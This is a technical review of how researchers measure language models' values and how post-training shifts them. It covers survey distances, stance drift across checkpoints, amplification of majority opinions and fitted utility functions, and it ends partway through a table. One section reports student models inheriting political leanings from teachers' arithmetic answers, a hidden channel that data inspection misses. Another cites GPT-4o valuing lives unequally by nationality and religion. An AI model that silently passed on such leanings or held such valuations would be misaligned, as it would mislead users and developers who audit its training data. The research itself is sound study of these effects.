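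| | Yes to religion | Yes to mothers at home | Correlation | MSD from people | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | +1 | | |
| Model X | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Model Y | 50% | 50% | −1 | 0 | 2.83 |

MSD, KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance for each question are all zero for both models, although every answer pair that model Y produces is one that no person gives. Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to catch such cases. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across repeated runs of the model, and arranges each set of correlations in a square table R. The distance is the size of the difference:

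D = ‖R_model − R_people‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ ( R_model,ij − R_people,ij )² )

For model X, the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so D is √2 = 1.41. For model Y, they each differ by 2, so D is √8 = 2.83.

Libovický tried this with 143 WVS questions on four post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. He removed questions about income, health and personal experience, and reworded others to make them less personal, for example replacing "your life" with "human life". Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and he treated each conversation as one respondent. The table shows the distances from American respondents when the models wrote a justification before each answer and their answers were sampled at random in the usual way. The last row gives the range of distances between pairs of countries.

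| | MSD | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Between countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.07–0.44 | 0.64–0.95 |

Mistral's average answers are as close to Americans' answers as those of some other Western countries are. But the pattern of correlations among its answers is further from the American pattern than that of any country in the comparison, mainly because its answers are too consistent with one another. The overall size of Mistral's correlation table is 2.80, against about 1.66 for people, so one of its answers predicts the others much better than a person's would. A researcher who used such a model to simulate a thousand voters would get plausible totals for each question but too few voters with mixed views.

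Some of the excess could come from the method, because a model's early answers in a conversation influence its later ones. Chance correlations could also contribute. With a hundred conversations, two unrelated questions typically show a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, and 143 questions form 10,153 pairs. The human samples ranged from 1,200 to 3,036 people, so their chance correlations would be only 0.02 to 0.03. This noise could inflate every model's distance, but it wouldn't explain why Mistral's correlations are so much stronger than Llama's if both had the same number of conversations.

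### Ranking 140 statements

A survey lets a respondent rate everything as important. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* by using a Q-sort, a method from psychology in which a person sorts statements into columns of fixed size. Their 140 moral statements went into nine columns, which ran from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest) and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Thirty-five people dragged the statements into the columns. Twelve models instead ranked all 140 from highest to lowest priority, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model produced ten rankings at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its output is.

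The researchers then grouped people with similar sorts and built a typical sort for each group's viewpoint. They named the three viewpoints Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). A statement placed at +4, +1 and −2 in the three typical sorts becomes the point (4, 1, −2). Two statements lie close together if they have similar priority in each typical sort, so the 140 points form a map of how people organise the statements.

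Zheng and colleagues built a similar map for the models from the ten repeated runs, using the three main patterns of variation in the rankings. They compared the maps with representational similarity analysis, applied to the distances between statements, and with Procrustes similarity, which rotates one map to best fit the other and then correlates the coordinates. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps.

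| Model, temperature 0 | Correlation between its own runs | Procrustes similarity to people | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |

No model's map was close to the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same ranking every time, but its map had almost nothing in common with the human map, so consistency is not evidence of human-like values.

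The undefined scores point to a weakness in the method. Qwen3-32B produced identical rankings, so there was no variation to build a map from. A model that reproduced one person's sort exactly ten times in a row would also get no score. The human map comes from differences between people, while the model's comes from differences between runs of the same model, so the two may differ in structure even if the model's priorities are entirely human.

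A simpler check by Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem. It correlates each model's average ranking with the best-matching of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest 0.332. Unrelated rankings of 140 statements typically correlate at about 0.08 in either direction, so many of the models did barely better than chance. Either the models order moral priorities very differently from these 35 people, or ranking 140 statements in a single response is a poor way to measure the models' priorities. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because GPT-5.1's average rankings under different prompt wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature 0.

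### Answers that change with the format

Models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions are unstable too, not just their long rankings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from a collection that combines WVS and Pew items. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same 0-to-1 scale. If anything, this comparison understates the instability, because their measure weights the mean under each format by that format's share of the answers. With two equally common formats, it equals half the difference between the means.

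Asking indirectly did not make the results stable. The researchers asked the models to choose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as long-term and short-term orientation. The results changed substantially when the model was asked for reasons before the rating, or was told that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager. In a separate test on choices about human lives, adding a neutral option removed the model's apparent preferences.

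Decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, affects the measured distance as much as wording does. Libovický measured an MSD of 0.188 between Mistral and Americans with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and 0.022 with sampling. The first figure is well above the distance between Germany and Iran, while the second is typical of two Western countries. He found that MSD needs about a hundred samples to stabilize and KL divergence several hundred, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

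Khan and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as showing that evaluations of models' values are fundamentally invalid. Question order and scale design affect human answers too, which is why survey researchers test for these effects. Researchers can deliberately vary the format and report the spread of results, instead of treating the result from one format as the model's value. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

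Some of the format effect may cancel out when a trained model is compared with its base model. Suppose the base model scores 0.60 on a value with the options in one order and 0.40 in the other, and the trained model scores 0.75 and 0.55. Training raised the score by 0.15 in both orders, even though each model's score differs by 0.20 between orders. But training can change how sensitive a model is to format. If the trained model scored 0.65 in both orders, the increase would be 0.05 or 0.25, depending on the order. The reversals between direct answers and reasoning in the Qwen and Llama pairs show that this is a real risk, so a claim of drift should hold in every format the researcher tries.

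Short questionnaires are also a problem because agreement on some values may not extend to others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the six. With few dimensions, the groupings matched the full one barely better than chance, both in the human data and in the models' answers. A model that resembles Germans in its attitudes to authority may therefore resemble people from another country in its attitudes to risk.

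### Metrics that rank models differently

Researchers have not settled on how to measure the distance between models' survey answers and people's. Libovický lists 25 studies that gave models standardised surveys, and their metrics include accuracy, MSD, KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and, in *Which Humans?*, the fixation index. The choice affects the conclusion, since MSD and KL divergence correlated at only 0.465 across his own experiments. The correlation was 0.832 for Mistral but 0.276 for Llama 3, so a change that moved Llama closer to people on one metric often did little on the other.

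The self-correlation distance correlated negatively with MSD, at −0.389. Settings that brought a model's averages closer to people's tended to make the structure of its answers worse. This can happen if a model has learned what a typical American answers and repeats it with small variations, because its averages will be good but its simulated respondents will be too much alike. A developer who trained a model on survey answers and checked only the averages could produce this result.

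These metrics measure different things, so the weak correlation between them is not a serious objection to using them. MSD measures differences in the average respondent, KL and Wasserstein distances measure differences in the range of respondents, and self-correlation distance measures differences in how each respondent's opinions relate to one another. A model can improve on one metric and get worse on another, so a single number is not enough to call it "closer to humans".

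### Which humans

A "global average" of human respondents also depends on how many people the survey interviewed in each country. The WVS samples that Libovický used include 3,036 people from China and 1,200 from Czechia. China has about 130 times as many inhabitants, so if a researcher pools the respondents without weights, each Czech counts about 50 times as much as each Chinese person. A model could move toward the pooled average while moving away from the average person. Since Zhang and colleagues report that the means account for most of the gap, the weighting could matter a good deal for the distance to the global average, though it matters less for the distance to the closest country.

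The 35 people in the Q-sort study live in 22 countries and have 17 native languages among them, but they aren't a representative sample of any population. Zheng and colleagues wanted to find distinct viewpoints, and small, deliberately varied samples are normal for that purpose. Their results can show that a model's priorities differ from the three viewpoints the study found, but another group of people might still share those priorities.

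Researchers can also choose the comparison by prompting the model to answer as a member of a particular nation. Khan and colleagues did this for 15 countries and compared the distance between models and people with the distance between countries. With a prompt that described the culture, models were on average 6.14 times as far from people as countries were from one another. With a prompt optimised on half of the questions and the human answers to them, the ratio fell to 1.94. Models were still farther from people than countries were from one another, but most of the excess distance disappeared without any change to the models' weights. The larger ratio therefore reflected the prompt at least as much as the model.

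All these comparisons assume that an assistant ought to share the values people hold for themselves. Shen and colleagues instead asked people which values an AI assistant should uphold when it helps with healthcare, education, writing or public finance. These can differ from people's own values. In a hypothetical case, people rate pleasure at 0.8 in their own lives but at 0.3 as a guide for a medical assistant. A model that scores 0.3 would then differ by 0.5 from people's rating for themselves but match their rating for the assistant.

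The models also matched human respondents poorly. People often endorsed national security as a value for AI to uphold, while the models largely rejected it. Shen and colleagues reduced every answer to agree or disagree and measured the match with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, and no model scored above 0.529. They also calculated the absolute difference between the average human and model ratings for each of the 56 values. But their 112 participants were spread over seven countries and four scenarios, an average of four people per combination. That may be enough to reveal a large disagreement about national security, but it is too few to show how Indians and Canadians differ over what a medical assistant should value.

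## Stances in free text and survey answers, checkpoint by checkpoint

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant measures only the total change. To find out which stage of training caused it, a researcher has to ask the model the same questions at many checkpoints.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on eleven topics from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They excluded factual questions such as "What is the current immigration rate?" GPT-4o gives each answer a probability for each of the three stances instead of a single label, so an ambivalent answer might count as 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral. The average of these probabilities over a topic is the stance distribution v.

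Drift magnitude is the change in the share of one stance s between a checkpoint t and a later checkpoint t′:

M(s) = v(s at t′) − v(s at t)

The three shares always add up to 1, so the three magnitudes add up to 0. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that a stance needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest share. In a made-up run of 1,000 steps, support might develop like this:

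| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.58 to 0.66, support enters it at step 400, so the drift time is 0.4. The drift magnitude over the whole run is only +0.10, although support had risen by 0.32 at its peak. The full curve is worth plotting because the later fall can't be seen from the drift time or the drift magnitude.

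Drift time also means little when a stance has hardly drifted, because even a flat, noisy curve has a highest point. In one of the PPO runs, support for immigration changed by 0.00 and still had a drift time of 0.34.

### The fine-tuning data sets the profile

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets. They used about 256,000 WildChat examples from real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about 47,000 synthetic Alpaca examples from an older OpenAI model.

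On WildChat, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint after the start, and the change may have come sooner. On Alpaca, the same model's neutral share rose by only 0.01 while support rose by 0.15, so opposition fell by about 0.16.

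SFT makes the example responses, and the stances they express, more probable. The researchers also classified the training examples closest to their questions and found that 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach views on immigration. WildChat's neutrality mostly reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the question in a balanced way.

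These models are small and the datasets are old. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence of the same pattern in a commercial model's safety behaviour. Safety behaviour overlaps with values but does not cover views on abortion or immigration.

### Ordinary preference data

The researchers next applied three forms of preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models, using two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The table shows how much support changed on three topics after training on UltraFeedback.

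| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO's drift of 0.27 on climate change is about 70% of the shift toward neutrality that WildChat produced on immigration, so Bhatia and colleagues understate this case when they describe the drift from ordinary preference data as minimal to none. The changes from preference data are still smaller than the largest ones from SFT, which the researchers plausibly attribute to what they call a low value gap.

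A pair's value gap is the distance between the stance distributions of its two responses. It is 0 if both take the same stance and √2 (about 1.41) if one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs have a gap close to 0 and differ instead in length, tone or style. DPO and the reward model behind PPO learn only from differences between the chosen and rejected responses, so a stance that both share cancels out.

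Stances can still drift as a side effect of other differences. The share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases in the table, by 0.05 to 0.24. UltraFeedback rates responses partly on helpfulness, and refusals are rarely helpful, so training may have removed refusals and, with them, some of the neutral answers.

### Pairs with opposed values

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one response in favour of the topic and one against it. The chosen response was always the supportive one in one condition and the opposing one in the other. The table shows how much the favoured stance on immigration rose in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

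| Method | From WildChat, support favoured | From WildChat, opposition favoured | From Alpaca, support favoured | From Alpaca, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

DPO clearly can change stances when the two responses in a preference pair express different values. The Alpaca columns may be unreliable, because the published magnitudes for Llama and Qwen are identical in every cell. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, but it is unclear which.

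According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance that the SFT model already holds, but only partly instils one that it rarely expresses. For example, suppose training multiplies the odds of the favoured stance by 20. A stance that starts at even odds then reaches a probability of 95%, while one that starts at odds of 1 to 20 reaches only 50%.

This pattern doesn't always hold. DPO raised the same WildChat model's opposition to abortion by 0.90, so the model must have gone from rarely opposing it (0.10 or less) to nearly always opposing it (0.90 or more).

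### How much the KL penalty explains

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from the SFT checkpoint. When they varied the penalty's coefficient β, higher values kept stances closer to their starting point.

But their main runs used a β of only 0.05. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. When Δr is 0.2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response only 55% of the time, but a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. A reward model trained on pairs in which one stance always wins should produce differences larger than 0.2, so PPO probably stopped well short of its optimum.

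The learning rate is another possible explanation. PPO and SimPO both ran at a twentieth of DPO's learning rate, so comparing the methods also means comparing step sizes. The researchers suggest that SimPO's training signal weakens once the chosen response leads by a target margin. But DPO's loss also flattens as the lead grows, and a positive margin only increases the lead needed for this to happen. Changing the margin also made little difference in their tests. Running the methods at equal learning rates would help separate these explanations.

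For DPO, the researchers report that a smaller β kept the model closer to its reference. This is the opposite of what the formula predicts at the optimum, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses β to control drift.

### Amplifying a mixture of opinions

Liu and colleagues controlled the mix of stances, which had been accidental in WildChat and Alpaca. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and produced 25 rewordings of each. They then attached one group's majority answer to a share p of the examples and the other group's to the rest, varying p from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each model went through one of five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or SFT then both in either order.

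The amplification score compares a model's agreement score, Agr, with the mixture it learned from:

Amp = Agr − p, if p is above 0.5  
Amp = p − Agr, if p is below 0.5

Llama-3.1-8B had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a corpus with 60% Democratic opinions, which gives an amplification score of 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12. With 40% Democratic opinions, its agreement score was 0.26 and its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = +0.14. In both cases, the model leaned further toward the larger group than its corpus did.

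The average score was positive in 44 of 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path on questions that the training data covered in different wording. It was negative in 43 of 45 on questions that the data did not cover, where the shift was smaller.

Some of the amplification comes from the score itself. A model that reproduced a 60% mixture perfectly would put 60% of its probability on the Democratic answer to every question. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so this model would score 1.0 and appear to amplify by 0.40.

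Liu and colleagues also calculated a version from full answer distributions, using the model's Wasserstein distances to the two groups. Amplification shrank for all five paths, most for SFT, but did not disappear. This version has a similar weakness when the groups are close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, a model that says yes 60% of the time lies beyond the Democrats and also scores 1.0.

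Evidence for real amplification is stronger after DPO, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. On a scale from 0 (equal probability for every option) to 1 (certainty), models trained on a balanced corpus scored below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. Training and testing the models with written reasoning before each answer brought their level of agreement close to that in the training mixture.

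### Which preferences survive further training

Liu and colleagues found that if a model already prefers one group's answers, a second round of SFT on a balanced corpus can remove the preference, while DPO on the same corpus leaves most of it.

The two loss functions explain why. Let q be the share of examples that favour answer A over answer B. For SFT, the average loss is

−q · ln p(A) − (1 − q) · ln p(B)

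With only these two answers, this is lowest when p(A) = q, wherever the model started. DPO instead fits the change from its reference model. Its loss is lowest when

odds of A = reference odds of A · ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

When q is 0.5, the last factor is 1 and the best model is the reference itself. If β is 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, and the reference odds are 99 to 1 against A, the odds become even when (q/(1 − q))¹⁰ = 99, or q = 0.61. A developer would therefore need 61% of the examples to favour A just to reach even odds.

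The experimental results were fairly close to this. A Llama checkpoint that had learned only Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with up to 60% Democratic answers. It was roughly neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80% and above.

GRPO could not move the same checkpoint into the neutral range at any mixture, even with 100% Democratic answers. For each question, GRPO samples eight answers, rewards those that match the target, and updates the model based on the differences in reward. If the model gives the Democratic answer 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of the groups of eight include that answer. In the other groups, no answer earns a reward, so there are no differences for the model to learn from.

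Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so a model can keep an old preference even when no explicit training term holds it close to its earlier version. Preferences were especially persistent with the sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO. No final mixture restored equal agreement for 4 of Llama's 11 starting checkpoints, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's.

### Preferences in arithmetic answers

All these shifts came from training data that expressed opinions. Liu and colleagues then tested whether data without opinions could pass on a preference. They chose pairs of Llama checkpoints as teachers, one leaning toward each group, and had every teacher answer 5,000 questions from a task dataset. The three datasets were WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous blank to fill), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the teachers'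 answers.

The students took on their teachers' leanings. The researchers subtracted one student's agreement score from that of the opposing teacher's student, and the difference was positive for every training path, task dataset, pair of groups and student model, including on opinion questions that the teachers' own training had not covered.

Some of the transfer could come from a habit of picking certain option numbers. A teacher that tends to pick option 2 would pass this habit on through WinoGrande, where the options are numbered, and it could then affect the student's survey answers. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the gap also appeared with the arithmetic answers, which are free text. Liu and colleagues did not identify what in those answers carries the preference.

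This is a serious problem for any metric that inspects training data. In WildChat and Alpaca, the stances in the data matched the direction of the drift. In a set of arithmetic solutions, the same procedure would probably find no examples about immigration or abortion, so a developer would predict no drift. It is safer to measure the student itself and record which model wrote its training answers. A second student trained on answers from a teacher with different leanings is also a useful control, because comparing one student before and after training would not separate the inherited preference from the other effects of the task data.

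### What a stance label leaves out

Stance tracking relies on a classifier that is itself a post-trained model with its own biases. When Bhatia and colleagues reclassified 25,000 responses with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93.38% of cases. This agreement makes it less likely that the labels reflect a quirk of one model, but two commercial assistants may share a bias. The check against human judgment covered only a hundred responses.

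Even if a classifier's error rates stay constant, its errors don't cancel out between checkpoints when the mix of answers changes. Suppose it labels 10% of neutral answers as supportive. If the true neutral share rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of all answers wrongly labeled supportive rises from 0.04 to 0.08, which would look like a small drift toward support.

The labels can also be ambiguous. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to favour responses opposed to racism, the WildChat-trained Llama's share of answers labelled as supporting "racism" rose by 0.18, and the share labelled as opposing it rose by 0.15. The Qwen model showed the same pattern. This training seems unlikely to have made the models more racist. The classifier may have counted answers that take racism seriously as support for the topic.

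An agreeable model's answers also depend on which way the question leans. It will oppose immigration when asked whether immigration should stop, and support it when asked whether it helps the economy. Alpaca's tendency to express support could therefore partly reflect agreeableness. Asking every question in two opposite framings would separate agreeableness from a stable view.

A stance label also doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a position. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to disregard what came before and give the opposing group's answer. They tested this on Llama checkpoints that were all roughly neutral after two stages. The instruction flipped 58% of the answers it could have flipped in checkpoints that had been neutral from the start, but only 5 to 7% in those that had first learned a clear preference. Each group contained only two to four checkpoints, but checkpoints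 with similar agreement scores evidently can differ a great deal in how easily a prompt changes their answers.

Neutral answers are the hardest to interpret. A refusal and a fair summary of both sides get the same label, so a rise of 0.38 in neutrality could mean that a model has become more balanced or only that it has stopped answering. Splitting the neutral class, as the researchers did for the sample of WildChat examples, would help and take little work. Even then, a model that answers neutrally may have a preference that shows only in its choices.

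### Scoring values in any text

Fixed questions also limit what a researcher can find. Generative psychometrics, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, scores values in whatever a person or model has written. A language model first breaks the text into short, self-contained statements called perceptions, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for the purpose, then judges whether each perception is relevant to a value, such as universalism, and whether it supports or opposes that value. If the perception is relevant and takes a side, its score is

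w = p(support) − p(oppose)

The text's score is the average across its scored perceptions. For example, if three perceptions score 0.9, 0.7 and −0.4 for benevolence, the text scores 0.4.

On 200 test items about values absent from its training, the fine-tuned model classified relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and direction in 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Always answering "support" would have given the right direction 73% of the time, because 146 of the items supported their value.

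The method of Ye and colleagues works on any text, so it can put people and models on one scale. They applied it to 791 human blogs and 17 language models. But a blog about someone's week and an assistant's reply are very different kinds of text, so a fair comparison would need people and models to write in response to the same prompts. The stance curves of Bhatia and colleagues show only the distance between checkpoints, because their questions come without human answers.

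The evidence that the scores capture people's values is mixed. In the blogs, 86.6% of the individual scores pointed the same way as the author's average, but each of those scores was part of the average. Schwartz's ten values mostly fell into the groups his theory predicts. For four broad groups of values, the correlations with an established tool that counts value-related words were only 0.04 to 0.09. With 791 blogs, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.04. Ye and colleagues note that these correlations have the expected sign, but a blog's score on one tool barely predicts its score on the other.

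Generative psychometrics can miss drift toward neutrality, which is where WildChat had its largest effect. The method gives no score to statements that take no side, so they drop out of the average. Suppose a checkpoint produces 100 relevant statements about a value, of which 40 support it with a score of 0.8 and 60 are neutral. At a later checkpoint, 4 support it with the same score and 96 are neutral. The average is 0.8 both times, although the model has almost stopped expressing the value. Researchers who use the method on checkpoints should therefore also report what share of the statements received a score.

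## Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

A forced-choice prompt offers a model two outcomes and accepts only the letter of one of them, so the model cannot answer neutrally. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used many such choices to fit an elicited utility function, a set of numbers for the outcomes that reproduces the model's choices. Researchers can compare these functions between checkpoints, or between models and people given the same prompts.

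### From choices to numbers

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In some, the model receives something, such as a kayak or $500,000. Others describe the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates Earth. The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and ran it ten more times. If a model picks outcome x in 9 of 10 answers when x comes first and in 7 of 10 when x comes second, its probability of preferring x is 16/20, or 0.8.

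The swap is necessary because models sometimes favour a letter. On pairs where they had no clear preference, GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". A model that answers "A" in both orders gets a probability of 0.5 for each outcome. The researchers interpret this habit as the model's way of expressing indifference, since averaging over the two orders made the fitted functions much better at predicting held-out choices. The better fit doesn't settle whether they are right, because averaging would also improve it if the habit were a meaningless bias. A function that scores outcomes can't represent a bias toward a letter.

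With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask the model about. An algorithm therefore starts with a random selection of pairs, fits utilities to the model's choices, and selects more pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have appeared in few comparisons so far. It then refits the utilities and repeats the selection.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as if the model drew a fresh value from the curve at every comparison and chose the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

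P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The probability is Φ(0.6) = 0.73, so the model should choose x in about 73 of 100 comparisons. The fitting procedure looks for the means and standard deviations that best match all the observed probabilities at once.

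### Coherence rises with model size

A utility function can predict a model's choices only if those choices reflect some ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 chat models and tested the functions on choices left out of the fit. The functions were more accurate for larger models, which also chose more decisively and more often picked the same outcome when the options were reordered.

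Another test measured how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models.

These results show that the choices follow an order, but not that the order reflects values. A program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would predict its choices perfectly. A large model might similarly rank outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound, so the researchers looked for further signs of a value system.

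One test used linear probes trained to predict the fitted mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The probes used the activations for one outcome at a time, so these models encode something like a score for each outcome before comparing it with another. That score could also be a measure of pleasantness.

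Lotteries are a more demanding test. If a model gives $100 a utility of 2 and $0 a utility of 0, a 50% chance of each should have a utility of 1. The gap between the utility of a lottery and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as models got larger, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance by comparing "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with wins by particular candidates. A ranking by description length would fail this test, so the results support treating the sizes of the utilities, not just their order, as meaningful. However, they show only that the errors get smaller, not that any model passes exactly.

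### Why the utilities of large models look alike

Utility functions were more similar among more capable models, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and hypothesize that it comes from pretraining on overlapping data. If they are right, much of a large assistant's utility function comes from its base model, and post-training has changed it less than one might expect.

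The experiment can't confirm this because it compared only chat models, whose post-training overlaps too. Developers train assistants toward similar ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, and some use other developers' models to write their training data. Fitting utilities to base models as well would show whether the convergence exists before post-training. Christian and colleagues traced differences between Llama and Gemma to their pretraining, which shows that base models can have a lasting effect on values, but in that case the effect was to make the two families differ.

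Some of the convergence may also come from less noisy measurement of larger models. If the true utilities of any two models correlate at 0.9, and half of the variance in each small model's fitted utilities is noise, the observed correlation between two small models will be about 0.45. If noise makes up only 5% of the variance for each large model, the observed correlation between two large models will be about 0.86. The large models would appear to have converged even though the true correlation is the same at both sizes. Correcting for this would require fitting each model's utilities repeatedly to measure how consistent they are across fits.

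### How exchange rates work

The result that drew the most criticism concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives in a given country, for several values of N. They then fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here a is the slope, which shows how much the model cares about quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. An exchange rate between two goods X and Y is the pair of quantities at which the model is indifferent:

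a_X · ln N_X + b_X = a_Y · ln N_Y + b_Y

When both slopes equal a, this gives

N_X / N_Y = exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a )

The rate depends on the gap between the curves divided by their slope. A gap of 2.3 at a slope of 1 gives exp(2.3), or about 10 to 1, and so does a gap of 0.23 at a slope of 0.1. The table compares these two cases for lives in two countries, with the standard deviation of the difference set to 1, as in the earlier pair.

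| | Steep curves | Flat curves |
|---|---|---|
| Slope a | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gap in b | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Exchange rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Chooses one life in the favoured country over one in the other | 99% | 59% |
| Chooses 1,000 lives over one life in the same country | over 99% | 76% |

The first model nearly always favours one country, while the second barely favours it and has a high exchange rate mainly because it responds so weakly to the number of lives. Under the formula, it is correct to describe both as willing to trade ten lives for one, but that description is misleading for the second model.

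Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced by several generations, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Interpreting either figure requires the slopes of the fitted curves and the underlying choice probabilities. They note that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, and they drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. That threshold still allows a typical error of up to 0.22. If one curve were too high by that much, the exchange rate would change by a factor of 1.25 at a slope of 1 and by a factor of 9 at a slope of 0.1. Fitting each curve to several quantities reduces the error in its height, but flat curves remain far more sensitive to that error.

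If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity. For example, a model might give up ten US lives for one Japanese life and have a slope for Japanese lives that is 0.8 times its slope for US lives. It would then give up 10 · 1,000^0.8, or about 2,500, US lives for 1,000 Japanese lives, which is a rate of 2.5 to 1. A published rate should therefore include the quantity at which it holds.

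### Measuring the distance between two utility functions

A distance between two utility functions should ignore differences that come only from the choice of scale. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. But the distance should still count some changes that preserve the ranking. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes in the same order as utilities of 0, 1 and 10. An agent with the first set would be indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the worst and best, while an agent with the second set would prefer the coin toss.

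Mazeika and colleagues measured convergence with cosine similarity, which stays the same when utilities are multiplied by a positive constant but can change when a constant is added. Pearson correlation stays the same in both cases because it subtracts each list's average first. If the utilities already average zero, the two measures agree. The fitted utilities ran from about −3 to 3, which suggests that they averaged close to zero and that the sensitivity to added constants had little effect on the convergence result. With other scales it can distort the result severely, as two made-up pairs of utility functions show.

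| First function | Second function | Cosine similarity | Correlation | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
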